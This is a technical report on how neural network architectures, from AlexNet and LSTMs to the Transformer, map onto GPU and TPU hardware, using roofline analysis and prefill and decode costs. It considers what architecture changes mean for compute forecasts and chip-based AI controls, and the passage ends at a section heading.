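# Changes of Neural Network Architecture and Their Effect on Chips, Compute Forecasts and Hardware Controls

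## What a neural network asks of a chip

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose its architecture, which is how those operations are arranged and connected. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the operations that a training procedure sets from data. Since 2012 the dominant architecture has changed more than once. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across an image or signal, and recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, carrying a state forward. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, displaced both in most uses. Its attention operation mixes information between all positions in a sequence according to their computed similarity. Developers have since modified the Transformer.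 Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, and hybrid models replace some attention layers with layers that have a fixed-size memory.

AI chips are expensive and take years to design. Forecasters project AI progress from the amount of computation that developers can buy, and governments try to steer AI by restricting or monitoring the hardware. A new architecture that needed a different kind of chip, or got the same result from far fewer operations, could undermine both the forecasts and the controls. How likely that is depends on what the architectures have in common, which is mostly matrix multiplication.

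### Layers, weights and tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A layer that receives 1,000 numbers per token and produces 4,000, for example, has a matrix of 4 million weights. Each output is the sum of the 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or two floating-point operations (FLOP), which makes about 8 million FLOP per token. The layer then applies a simple function to each of the 4,000 results separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without these element-wise steps, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix, but the steps require only a few thousand operations.

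Real layers are more elaborate versions of the same thing. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, counts seven multiplications by weight matrices in a standard Transformer layer. Attention adds two more matrix multiplications, in which both matrices hold data from the sequence. Everything else takes little enough compute to ignore in a first estimate.

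The textbook also explains that designers keep returning to matrix multiplication because larger multiplications do more arithmetic on each number fetched, a property few other operations have. Doubling the width of two square matrices increases the arithmetic needed to multiply them eightfold, but the data to fetch only fourfold.

### Counting the operations

Training shows the network examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Inference is the use of the finished network. In training, each token first goes forward through the layers, at 2 FLOP per weight. A backward pass then does two multiplications of the same size for every matrix: one finds how the error would change with the weights, the other how it would change with the layer's inputs, so that the layer before can repeat the calculation. That adds 4 FLOP per weight, and it gives the standard rule:

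training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

People often write this as 6ND. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the same figure.

The 6 comes from matrix multiplication and isn't specific to the Transformer, but the rule assumes that each token uses each weight once. A convolutional network reuses its filters at many positions, and a mixture-of-experts model doesn't use most of its weights for any given token, so N has to be counted differently for these networks. The rule also leaves out the multiplications inside attention. According to How To Scale Your Model, these dominate training only when the number of tokens in the text exceeds about eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens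 for a model with a width of 8,000.

Three terms build on this count. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to compute, data or size. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the error in predicting the next word falls as training compute rises. A compute-based forecast is an estimate of future capability based on how much training compute developers are projected to have. It is usually corrected for compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same result. A hardware-based control is a rule or mechanism that acts on AI through chips, such as an export limit, a reporting duty or a function built into the chip.

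### What an accelerator contains

An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic. The two best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The TPU is an ASIC, a chip designed for one class of task. For this report's purposes, both have the same five parts.

The matrix unit does most of the arithmetic. In a TPU it is a systolic array, a grid of small multipliers in which each cell multiplies, adds and passes the result to the next cell without going back to memory. The grid in TPU v2, Google's first training chip, was 128 cells by 128 and did 32,768 operations per clock cycle, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Chips have such units because fetching and controlling instructions takes a lot of energy. *Hardware Specialization* (2025), a lecture from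 Stanford's parallel computing course CS149, presents estimates that this overhead adds about 2,000 per cent to the energy of a single multiply-and-add, but only 27 per cent to that of an instruction that multiplies two small matrices.

The vector unit handles the element-wise steps and is much slower than the matrix unit. According to the lecture, Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second in its matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, and 134 trillion in its vector units. An architecture whose operations cannot be written as matrix multiplications therefore runs at less than a seventh of the chip's peak speed.

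Two kinds of memory supply these units with data: a fast but tiny on-chip memory, and a larger, slower main memory, which is usually stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mounted beside the processor. Google's Ironwood TPU, released in 2025, has 128 MiB of on-chip memory and 192 GiB of main memory, a ratio of about 1 to 1,500. To multiply two matrices, the chip copies blocks of them from main memory to on-chip memory, feeds those blocks to the matrix unit and writes the results back, while already copying the next blocks. Moving data over a longer distance takes more energy as well as more time. Patel and Singh give a figure of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit read from off-chip memory on an older manufacturing process, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip.

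The last part is the links to other chips, which large models need because no single chip can hold or train one. These links are even slower than main memory. On the TPU v5p, from 2023, a link has about one twenty-fifth of main memory's bandwidth, based on figures in the chapter *How to Think About TPUs* of *How To Scale Your Model*.

### Framework, compiler and kernel

Researchers describe a model in a few lines per layer, using a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, rather than writing instructions for matrix units. The compiler turns this description into a sequence of kernels, which are programs that each run one operation on the accelerator.

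OpenXLA, the project behind the XLA compiler, gives the example of multiplying y by z, adding x, and summing the result. Run as separate operations, this takes three kernels, which pass intermediate results through main memory. XLA fuses the three into one kernel that keeps the intermediate values in registers on the chip, which reduces memory traffic without changing the arithmetic. OpenXLA describes fusion as the compiler's single most important optimization.

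Compilers do not find every optimization. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) reports that although PyTorch comes with a large set of ready-made operations, many performance-critical computations still depend on kernels that specialists write by hand, in Nvidia's CUDA language or the simpler Triton. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-written kernels as tightly coupled to particular chips and workloads, and argues that kernel quality often affects a system's speed more than the hardware's peak performance does. A new architecture may therefore run slowly on a chip that suits it because nobody has written the kernels yet.

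### The roofline rule

A chip has a peak speed, in FLOP per second, and a memory bandwidth, in bytes per second. Which of them limits a given program depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, stated the rule in the form that engineers still use:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

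On a graph of speed against intensity, this rule is a line that slopes up and then goes flat, like a roof, hence the name. The corner, called the ridge point, is at the intensity equal to peak speed divided by bandwidth. Programs to the left of it are memory-bound, so extra arithmetic units would not speed them up, while programs to the right are compute-bound. The rule gives only an upper limit on speed, since it assumes that loading and computing overlap perfectly. Even compute-bound work on an H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85 per cent of the advertised peak, according to the chapter *All About Rooflines* in *How To Scale Your Model*.

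Williams and colleagues used two AMD processors to show how the ridge point moves. The newer one could do slightly more than four times as much arithmetic per second with the same memory, which raised the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. Accelerators have since reached much higher ridge points. The speeds and bandwidths below come from Jouppi and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them. BF16 and FP8 are 16-bit and 8-bit number formats.

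| Chip | Year | Peak (TFLOP per second) | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Share of peak when decoding for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2, BF16 | 2017 | 46 | 700 | 66 | 1.5% |
| TPU v3, BF16 | 2018 | 123 | 900 | 137 | 0.7% |
| TPU v4, BF16 | 2021 | 275 | 1,200 | 229 | 0.4% |
| TPU v5p, BF16 | 2023 | 459 | 2,765 | 166 | 0.6% |
| Ironwood, BF16 | 2025 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 316 | 0.3% |
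| Ironwood, FP8 | 2025 | 4,614 | 7,300 | 632 | 0.3% |

The jump from 66 to 632 somewhat overstates the change, because a factor of two comes from the shorter number format. Measured in BF16 throughout, the ridge point rose nearly fivefold, because peak speed grew 50 times and bandwidth only about ten times. Nvidia's chips show a similar trend. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. TPU v5p is an exception, because Google gave it more memory bandwidth relative to its peak speed.

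### Prefill and decode

The last column of the table needs explaining because it looks like a mistake. A language model answers in two phases: prefill, when it reads the whole prompt at once, and decode, when it writes the answer one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text at every step, the model stores two sets of numbers for each past token, the keys that attention compares and the values that it combines. This store is called the KV cache, and decode rereads it for every new token.

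Prefill and training place similar demands on a chip. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip reads each weight from memory once and uses it 1,000 times. In FP8, this puts the intensity well above 1,000 operations per byte, comfortably past even Ironwood's ridge point.

Decoding for one user is the opposite case. The chip loads each weight from main memory, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and doesn't need it again until the next token. That is 2 FLOP per weight loaded, the same count used in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026). An FP8 weight occupies one byte, so the intensity is 2 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, Ironwood's bandwidth of 7,300 GB per second supports 14.6 TFLOP per second, about 0.3 per cent of its peak of 4,614 TFLOP per second. BF16 gives the same share, because both the intensity and the peak halve.

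A 70-billion-parameter model in FP8 occupies 70 GB, which Ironwood takes at least 9.6 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic for one token would take only 0.03 milliseconds, so no improvement to the matrix unit would noticeably speed up the user's answer.

Operators recover much of the loss by serving many users together, so that the weights are read once for all of them. In FP8 the intensity is about twice the number of users, so Ironwood would need about 316 simultaneous conversations to reach its ridge point. But each user has a separate KV cache, so attention during decode stays at about one operation per byte in 16-bit formats, however many users there are. The caches also take up memory. *How To Scale Your Model*'s chapter *All About Transformer Inference* uses the example of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model whose weights take 26 GB. Each conversation of 8,192 tokens adds 6.7 GB of cache,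 so 240 of them would need about 1,600 GB, while the eight TPU v5e chips in the example have 128 GB in total. For Qwen3, a more recent model from Alibaba, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

### Where architectures differ, and the design delay

Seen from the chip, then, most of what distinguishes one architecture from another drops out. Three properties remain.

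Neural networks differ in how much of their work can run in parallel. A recurrent network has to finish the ninth word of a sentence before it can start on the tenth. During training, a Transformer processes all positions together, so the chip's matrix unit can do much larger multiplications.

Architectures also differ in how much memory traffic each operation needs, which arithmetic intensity measures. One architecture can take many times longer to run than another with the same FLOP count if it rereads a large cache and the other does not.

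The third is how much the chips must communicate with each other. The roofline rule applies here too, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. How To Scale Your Model considers two TPUs that each do half of a matrix multiplication and then swap partial sums. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if the dimension they split is longer than 8,755 numbers, so narrow layers are poorly suited to being split across many chips. Messages during decode are small and frequent, and Ma and Patterson argue that the delay on each one therefore matters more than link bandwidth.

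A design that does badly on these counts may never get a fair test. In *Scale a model on TPUs*, Google Cloud tells its customers that a 20 per cent gain on benchmarks is irrelevant if it reduces hardware efficiency by 20 per cent, and that promising architectures routinely fail because they cannot run efficiently at scale or because nobody did the work to make them efficient.

Chip designers face the same problem in reverse, with an added delay. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that designing, fabricating and deploying an accelerator takes two to three years, and Google's emissions accounting assumes that each TPU then serves for six. On those figures, a chip whose design starts in December 2026 will enter service in 2028 or 2029 and still be running in 2034 or 2035. Patel and Singh note that the major vendors now release new accelerators roughly every year, which lets them adjust their designs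 more often but does not shorten the wait for any one chip.

The designers therefore have to guess how future models will access memory, how large their matrices will be, how often they will reuse data, and how much networking they will need for each unit of arithmetic, according to SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*, a trade analysis. A narrower guess, if it is right, allows a more efficient chip. Stanford CS149's rule of thumb is that a fixed-function chip can do 100 to 1,000 times as much work per watt as an ordinary processor, but it costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to create and nobody can reprogram it afterwards. Google's engineers made a broader guess and designed for matrix multiplication in general. They had TPU v2 well under way in May 2016, a year before the Transformer was published, and in 2026 Transformers make up 74 per cent of the work on Google's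 training TPUs.

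## Convolutional and recurrent networks and the first chips built for them, 2012 to 2017

### AlexNet and its two graphics cards

A convolutional network now called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that the right category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

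Each filter in AlexNet's first layer covers a patch of the image measuring 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. The layer multiplies the 363 numbers in the patch by those weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern the filter has learned, such as an edge. The filter then moves four pixels and the layer repeats the calculation. The layer applies each of its 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions, so it uses every weight 3,025 times per image.

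AlexNet ends with three fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input, so these layers use each weight only once per image. The layer sizes in the paper imply that the five convolutional layers hold about 4 per cent of the network's 60 million weights but do about 92 per cent of its multiplications. The usual count of 2 FLOP per weight would therefore give only about a twelfth of the arithmetic AlexNet does per image.

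So much reuse suited graphics cards, which had plenty of arithmetic units, but the cards had little memory. The network the team wanted did not fit on Nvidia's GTX 580, a gaming card with 3 GB, so they put half of each layer's filters on one card and half on another. To limit traffic, they let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. The third convolutional layer read the outputs of both cards, while the second, fourth and fifth read only those on their own card. The team left out these connections because of the cards' limited memory, not for any reason related to vision. The two-card network's five-guess error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer.

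AlexNet took five to six days to train. Training would have taken longer with tanh, the smooth element-wise function that most networks then used. AlexNet instead used a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a test, a smaller network with this function reached the same training error six times faster than with tanh.

In the prologue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that most computer-vision researchers had believed people needed to design vision systems by hand. The field's leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design such a system. They thought the deep networks of the 1980s had disappointed because they needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had. In the 2012 paper, they had already written that their results should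 improve as faster GPUs and bigger datasets became available. Others quickly acted on this informal compute-based forecast. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) reported in *cuDNN* that most entries in the 2014 contest ran on GPUs.

### Convolution as matrix multiplication

Krizhevsky's team and other groups had each written their own GPU code for convolution, and they had to retune it for every new generation of GPUs. Nvidia took over this work with its cuDNN library, introduced in a paper by Chetlur and colleagues. The library relied on matrix multiplication, which Nvidia had already made fast.

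A small example shows how the conversion works. Take an image of 3 × 3 pixels and a filter of 2 × 2 weights:

```
image      filter
1 2 3      1 2
4 5 6      0 1
7 8 9
```

With the filter over the top left corner, the result is 1×1 + 2×2 + 0×4 + 1×5 = 10. The other three positions give 14, 22 and 26. To get the same four numbers from one matrix multiplication, write the filter as a row and each patch of the image as a column:

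```
                | 1 2 4 5 |
[ 1 2 0 1 ]  ×  | 2 3 5 6 |  =  [ 10 14 22 26 ]
                | 4 5 7 8 |
                | 5 6 8 9 |
```

More filters add rows to the left-hand matrix. More colours make its rows, and the columns of the other matrix, longer. Chetlur and colleagues work through the case of two such filters on a three-colour image, where a 2 × 12 matrix multiplies a 12 × 4 matrix. In general, K filters of R × S pixels and C colours, applied at P × Q positions in each of N images, become

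(K × CRS) matrix × (CRS × NPQ) matrix = (K × NPQ) matrix

AlexNet's first layer, processing 128 images at a time, multiplies a 96 × 363 matrix by a 363 × 387,200 matrix. The dimensions usually stay large throughout a network because they are products. Filters get smaller in later layers, but the number of channels grows from the few colours of the input image to many.

The drawback is that pixels in overlapping patches are copied. The pixel with value 5 lies in all four patches, so it appears four times in the patch matrix. In AlexNet's first layer, the 150,528 numbers of a single image would become 1.1 million, and writing them to main memory and reading them back would waste space and bandwidth. cuDNN avoids building the whole matrix by computing which pixels belong in the next small block and loading them straight into on-chip memory.

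Nvidia's engineers considered other ways to compute convolutions. Fourier transforms need fewer multiplications, but they use much more memory and work badly when the filter moves by more than one pixel at a time. Hand-written direct convolution can be very fast, but a convolution has 11 adjustable parameters, and different ranges of their values need separate code. Krizhevsky's later library, cuda-convnet2, slowed sharply at batches of 64 images or fewer, whereas cuDNN kept 86 per cent of its top speed with a batch of 16.

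cuDNN made Caffe, a popular framework for convolutional networks, 36 per cent faster on a standard model. It reached 23 to 35 per cent of peak speed on one Nvidia GPU and 30 to 51 per cent on a newer design, with no change to the user's code. Those percentages are modest by today's standards. For the history of hardware the portability mattered more: a chip designer who made matrix multiplication faster now made convolutional networks faster too, including ones that nobody had yet invented.

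### Why an LSTM has to wait

Speech and text come as sequences, and until 2017 the usual network for them was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997. At each step t it receives an input xₜ, such as a slice of sound or a word, and carries forward a memory cₜ and an output hₜ. Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016), in *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, work from the standard form:

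```
iₜ  = σ(Wi xₜ + Ri hₜ₋₁ + bi)       input gate
fₜ  = σ(Wf xₜ + Rf hₜ₋₁ + bf)       forget gate
oₜ  = σ(Wo xₜ + Ro hₜ₋₁ + bo)       output gate
c′ₜ = tanh(Wc xₜ + Rc hₜ₋₁ + bc)    candidate memory
cₜ  = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ c′ₜ          new memory
hₜ  = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)                 output
```

W and R are weight matrices and b is a list of constants. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two lists element by element, so a gate scales each value in the list it multiplies. The forget gate sets how much of each old memory value to keep, the input gate how much of the new candidate to add, and the output gate how much of the memory to pass on.

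Eight matrix multiplications account for nearly all the computation in each step, four with W and four with R. The multiplications with W are easy for a GPU because all the inputs x are available from the start, so the chip can combine many steps into one large multiplication. The multiplications with R need hₜ₋₁, which isn't available until the previous step has gone through all six equations. The chip therefore has to process the steps in order, and a 30-second recording can have 3,000 of them.

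A single step often has too little work to fill the chip. Appleyard and colleagues consider an LSTM with 512 output values, processing 64 sequences at once. Nvidia's routine divides each grouped multiplication into 16 blocks, but the M40 GPU has 24 processors, so at least a third of them sit idle. The chip also has to fetch the R matrices from main memory again at every step. Diamos, Sengupta and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent RNNs*, measured a plain recurrent layer on a Titan X GPU with four sequences at a time. It ran at 0.099 TFLOP per second, 1.6 per cent of the chip's peak of 6.144. At this batch size and with 32-bit weights, the chip performs only two operations for each byte it fetches, the same ratio as a present-day language model decoding for one user in FP8.

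### Batching, and keeping weights on the chip

The simplest remedy was batching, or running many sequences side by side, as operators of language models now do with their users' requests. In training, batching uses up memory because the backward pass needs the outputs of every step. Diamos and colleagues put these outputs at 1.3 GB for a layer of 1,760 units processing 64 long recordings, compared with 12.3 MB for the layer's weights. A 12 GB card could hold about nine such layers. When a company serves users, batching adds delay instead, because the first request has to wait for the rest of the batch.

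Better scheduling also helped. Appleyard and colleagues started with a version that ran every operation as a separate kernel and took 777 microseconds per LSTM step and layer. Grouping the four matrices that share an input cut this to 400. Running the W and R multiplications at the same time, and then fusing the element-wise operations into one kernel, brought it to 146. The last big gain came from overlapping the work of stacked layers. Once the first layer has finished step 1, the second can start on step 1 while the first does step 2. With four layers, the time fell to 70 microseconds, and the GPU ran at about two-thirds of its peak. Nvidia built these methods into the fifth version of cuDNN.

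That result depended on 64 sequences and four layers. Appleyard and colleagues also considered keeping the recurrent weights, the R matrices, on the chip between steps, but warned that such a program would break the assumptions of Nvidia's CUDA programming model and might fail unexpectedly. Diamos and colleagues, at Baidu, wrote such a program. The registers of a Titan X GPU, small stores beside its arithmetic units, hold about 5.5 MB in total, enough for the 5.3 MB of recurrent weights in a layer of 1,152 units. Their kernel loads these weights once and then runs all the steps. Each of the 24 processors keeps 48 rows of the matrix, computes 48 outputs, shares them with the others, and waits until all have finished before starting the next step. The team wrote a fast software barrier to coordinate this, because using a separate kernel for each step would have forced the chip to reload the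 weights.

Speed rose from 0.099 to 2.8 TFLOP per second with the same batch of four sequences. Small batches let Baidu spread one training run over 128 GPUs at about 30 per cent of peak, and train speech recognisers with 48 recurrent layers. But a layer had to fit in the registers, or it lost the whole benefit. Even when layers fit, GPUs still processed single requests inefficiently. *Evaluating and Enhancing Intel Stratix 10 FPGAs for Persistent Real-Time AI* reports that a later Nvidia Volta GPU, running Nvidia's persistent kernels without batching, reached only about 6 per cent of its peak.

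Microsoft built Project Brainwave for Bing and other products that had to answer immediately. It ran on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and kept the model's weights in their on-chip memory. *Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave* (2018) describes how Microsoft divided large models among several FPGAs attached directly to the data centre network. In the August 2017 demonstration, a large GRU (a recurrent network similar to the LSTM but with fewer gates) ran at 39.5 TFLOP per second and answered each request in under a millisecond without batching, according to *Microsoft unveils Project Brainwave for real-time AI* (Burger, 2017). Microsoft's own 8-bit number format contributed to that speed.

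Burger also complained that chip makers liked to demonstrate their chips on convolutional networks, which easily reach high speeds because they do so much arithmetic per byte. He said these results were little guide to performance on LSTMs. He had an interest in saying so, but Google's measurements of its own chip support his claim.

### TPU v1 and Google's workload in 2016

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the speech networks on ordinary processors. It started an urgent project to build a chip for inference, and 15 months later the first TPU was in its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip and its performance on real products.

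Most of the design served one matrix unit, a systolic array of 256 × 256 cells for 8-bit integers. At 700 million cycles per second, the 65,536 cells could do 92 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Control logic took up only 2 per cent of the chip's area. The weights came from ordinary memory at 34 GB per second, so to reach its peak speed the chip had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-adds per byte of weights (its ridge point), or 2,700 operations counting multiplications and additions separately.

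In July 2016, multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of fully connected layers) made up 61 per cent of the work on Google's TPUs, LSTMs 29 per cent and convolutional networks 5 per cent. The paper covers two applications of each kind. In the table below, the limit set by memory is bandwidth multiplied by intensity, following the roofline rule. Google measured the other speeds.

| Application | Multiply-and-adds per byte of weights | Limit set by memory (TOPS) | Speed reached (TOPS) | Share of peak |
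|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron 0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 13% |
| Perceptron 1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 11% |
| LSTM 0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4% |
| LSTM 1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 3% |
| Convolutional 0 | 2,888 | above peak | 86.0 | 93% |
| Convolutional 1 | 1,750 | above peak | 14.1 | 15% |

Only one application came close to the chip's peak, and it belonged to a kind of network that made up 5 per cent of the work. The kinds that made up 90 per cent of the work ran at 13 per cent of peak or less, and for most of them memory accounts for nearly all of the shortfall.

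Two of the rows, LSTM 1 and Convolutional 1, need further explanation. LSTM 1 uses 600 × 600 matrices. Each takes up nine 256 × 256 blocks, leaving about 39 per cent of the cells in those blocks without useful weights. A larger grid would have made this worse. Google estimated that a 512 × 512 grid would take 32 microseconds to process such a matrix, compared with 18 for the existing grid. Convolutional 1 has some layers with too few channels to fill the grid. It also has four fully connected layers, and the chip spent about 35 per cent of its cycles waiting for their weights.

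In 2014 some at Google expected applications to collect large batches, which would have let the perceptrons and LSTMs do more operations per byte read from memory. But developers cared more about response time. The team behind LSTM 1 first asked for answers within 10 milliseconds and later within 7, which left no time to gather a large batch. The forecast failed because it misjudged how people would use the networks, and the mix of architectures had little to do with it.

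Even so, the TPU ran about 15 times as fast as the Nvidia K80 GPU in the same data centres, weighted by the actual workload, partly because the GPU could not meet the time limits with large batches either. One application, LSTM 1, ran no faster on the TPU than on the K80. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that using the K80's type of memory would have made the TPU 3.2 times as fast on Google's workload and added about 10 watts per chip to its power use. Raising the clock speed alone would have made almost no difference. Google's next TPU used high-bandwidth memory.

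Academic chip designers concentrated on convolutional networks. At the main computer architecture conference of 2016, all nine papers proposing neural network accelerators dealt with convolutional networks, and only two mentioned any other kind. Jouppi and colleagues suggested that the contests had made convolutional networks prominent, and asked the field to work on perceptrons and LSTMs with at least as much enthusiasm.

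### Frameworks and fixed graphs

The frameworks of the period made some architectures easier to express than others. Caffe, from Berkeley, took a plain text file that listed the network's layers in order. Theano, from the University of Montreal, and TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015, were more general. In both, the user's program first described the whole computation as a graph of operations, and the framework optimised the graph before running any data through it.

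A fixed graph suits a convolutional network because every image goes through the same operations at the same sizes. AlexNet, for example, was trained on photographs that had all been rescaled to 256 × 256 pixels. The software can therefore plan memory, choose kernels and fuse operations once, then reuse the plan millions of times. The TPU also relied on fixed graphs, since its driver compiled a model the first time it ran and kept the resulting program for all later runs. Google's six applications each had only 100 to 1,500 lines of TensorFlow code, and the engineers credit TensorFlow with making them easy to move to the TPU, which worked quite differently from a GPU.

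Sequences vary in length. Baidu's speech recordings averaged about 350 steps, but the longest had 3,000. A programmer using a fixed graph could build it for the longest sequence and pad the rest with blanks, but on data like Baidu's this would waste almost 90 per cent of the steps. Sorting the recordings into groups of similar length reduced the waste but added work. Theano and TensorFlow also had special loop operations, but these were harder to write and debug than an ordinary loop. Networks whose shape depended on the input, such as those that follow the grammatical structure of each sentence, were even harder to write and debug.

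PyTorch, which Facebook released in early 2017, instead recorded operations as the program ran, so each example could have its own graph and a recurrent network could be written as an ordinary Python loop. However, software that receives operations one at a time cannot rearrange a whole network to run faster, and Appleyard and colleagues got their elevenfold speed-up by optimizing across steps and layers. Users of any framework could get most of that speed-up by calling cuDNN's ready-made LSTM or GRU, but a researcher who changed one of the gate equations had to use slower code. The standard LSTM therefore had a speed advantage over possible successors, regardless of which was more accurate.

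### What designers expected next

By late 2017 many people were designing chips for neural networks. Daniel Lo of Microsoft spoke of a "Cambrian explosion" of startups in a December talk, transcribed in *Accelerating Persistent Neural Networks at Datacenter Scale* (ezyang, 2017). The published plans mostly assumed larger versions of the networks then in use.

The TPU's designers expected neural networks to become sparse, with most of their weights zero, so that a chip could skip those weights. They left support for sparsity out of the first TPU for lack of time but gave it high priority for later designs. Baidu researchers also hoped to use sparsity in recurrent networks. *Exploring Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) estimates that an Nvidia P100 could hold a layer of about 2,600 units in its on-chip memory, 8,000 if 90 per cent of the weights were zero, and 24,000 if 99 per cent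 were. *Sparse Persistent RNNs* (2018) addresses the kernels that such layers would need.

Google's engineers found that more memory bandwidth was the best improvement they could make to the TPU, which streamed its weights from main memory. By contrast, Diamos and colleagues at Baidu modelled future versions of the Titan X and concluded that extra main-memory bandwidth would hardly help their recurrent kernels, which already kept the weights on the chip. 16-bit arithmetic would help those kernels most, followed by more on-chip memory. This conclusion held only as long as a layer's weights fit on the chip.

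Microsoft hedged against changes in neural networks by running Brainwave on chips with rewirable circuits. Burger argued that companies building fixed chips had to choose their operations and number formats at design time, whereas Brainwave could be adapted to a new research idea within weeks. Fowers, Ovtcharov and colleagues add in *A Configurable Cloud-Scale DNN Processor for Real-Time AI* (2018) that only one of Brainwave's techniques for fast single answers depended on rewirable circuits. A fixed chip could have used the others at a higher clock speed, but it would have been less adaptable.

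*E-PUR* (2017) describes a processor that runs only recurrent networks. Earlier LSTM chips stored all of a network's weights on the chip. E-PUR's designers expected LSTMs to become too large and deep for that, so they gave the chip room for only one layer's weights at a time, which reduced the storage sevenfold on average.

In a 2026 retrospective, Jouppi and colleagues put recurrent networks at less than 0.5 per cent of the work on Google's training TPUs. A chip built for LSTMs, such as E-PUR, would have had almost nothing left to run there.

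## The Transformer and the hardware that absorbed it, 2017 to 2026

### Attention as matrix multiplication

The LSTM left chips idle because each step could not start until the previous one had finished. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google, removed that wait by replacing recurrence entirely with attention, which let each position in a sequence draw directly on every other.

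An attention layer first multiplies each token's numbers by three weight matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To find how much token A should draw on token B, the layer multiplies A's query by B's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns A's scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output for A is the average of all the values, using those weights. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

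Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. The scores tend to grow with the length of the keys, and the division compensates for this. Vaswani's team suspected that very large scores would leave softmax almost flat, so that training could barely adjust the weights. Each layer runs several such calculations, called heads, side by side. The original model had eight heads with keys of 64 numbers. A feed-forward block follows, made of two ordinary weight matrices with an element-wise function between them.

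Vaswani and colleagues chose the Transformer's scoring function partly for its speed on existing hardware. They preferred the dot product to an older method, additive attention, which scores each pair of tokens with a small neural network. The two methods need about the same number of operations in theory, but the dot product is much faster and uses less memory in practice because it can be computed with highly optimized matrix multiplication code.

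"Attention Is All You Need" also compared attention with its predecessors for a sequence of n tokens, each represented by d numbers. The table gives growth rates without constant factors.

| Layer | Operations | Steps that must run in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | n² × d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional, filter width k | k × n × d² | constant | logₖ n (with spaced-out filters) |

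Attention needs fewer operations than recurrence when the sequence is shorter than the width. It needs about a tenth as many for a sentence of 50 tokens at a width of 512, but about 16 times as many for 128,000 tokens at a width of 8,192. In 2017, when the task was translating single sentences, attention therefore had three advantages over recurrence, which were fewer operations, fewer sequential steps and shorter paths between distant tokens. On long documents it keeps only the last two.

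The larger of the two main Transformer models trained for 3.5 days on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. It scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Google's recurrent system, GNMT, had scored 24.6 with the same estimated training compute, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smaller Transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of that compute. The Transformer estimates match the running time multiplied by the GPUs' speed, so they include time when the chips were idle. The Transformer's advantage in this comparison therefore combines more learning per operation with less idle time on the chips.

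### Parallel in training, one token at a time in use

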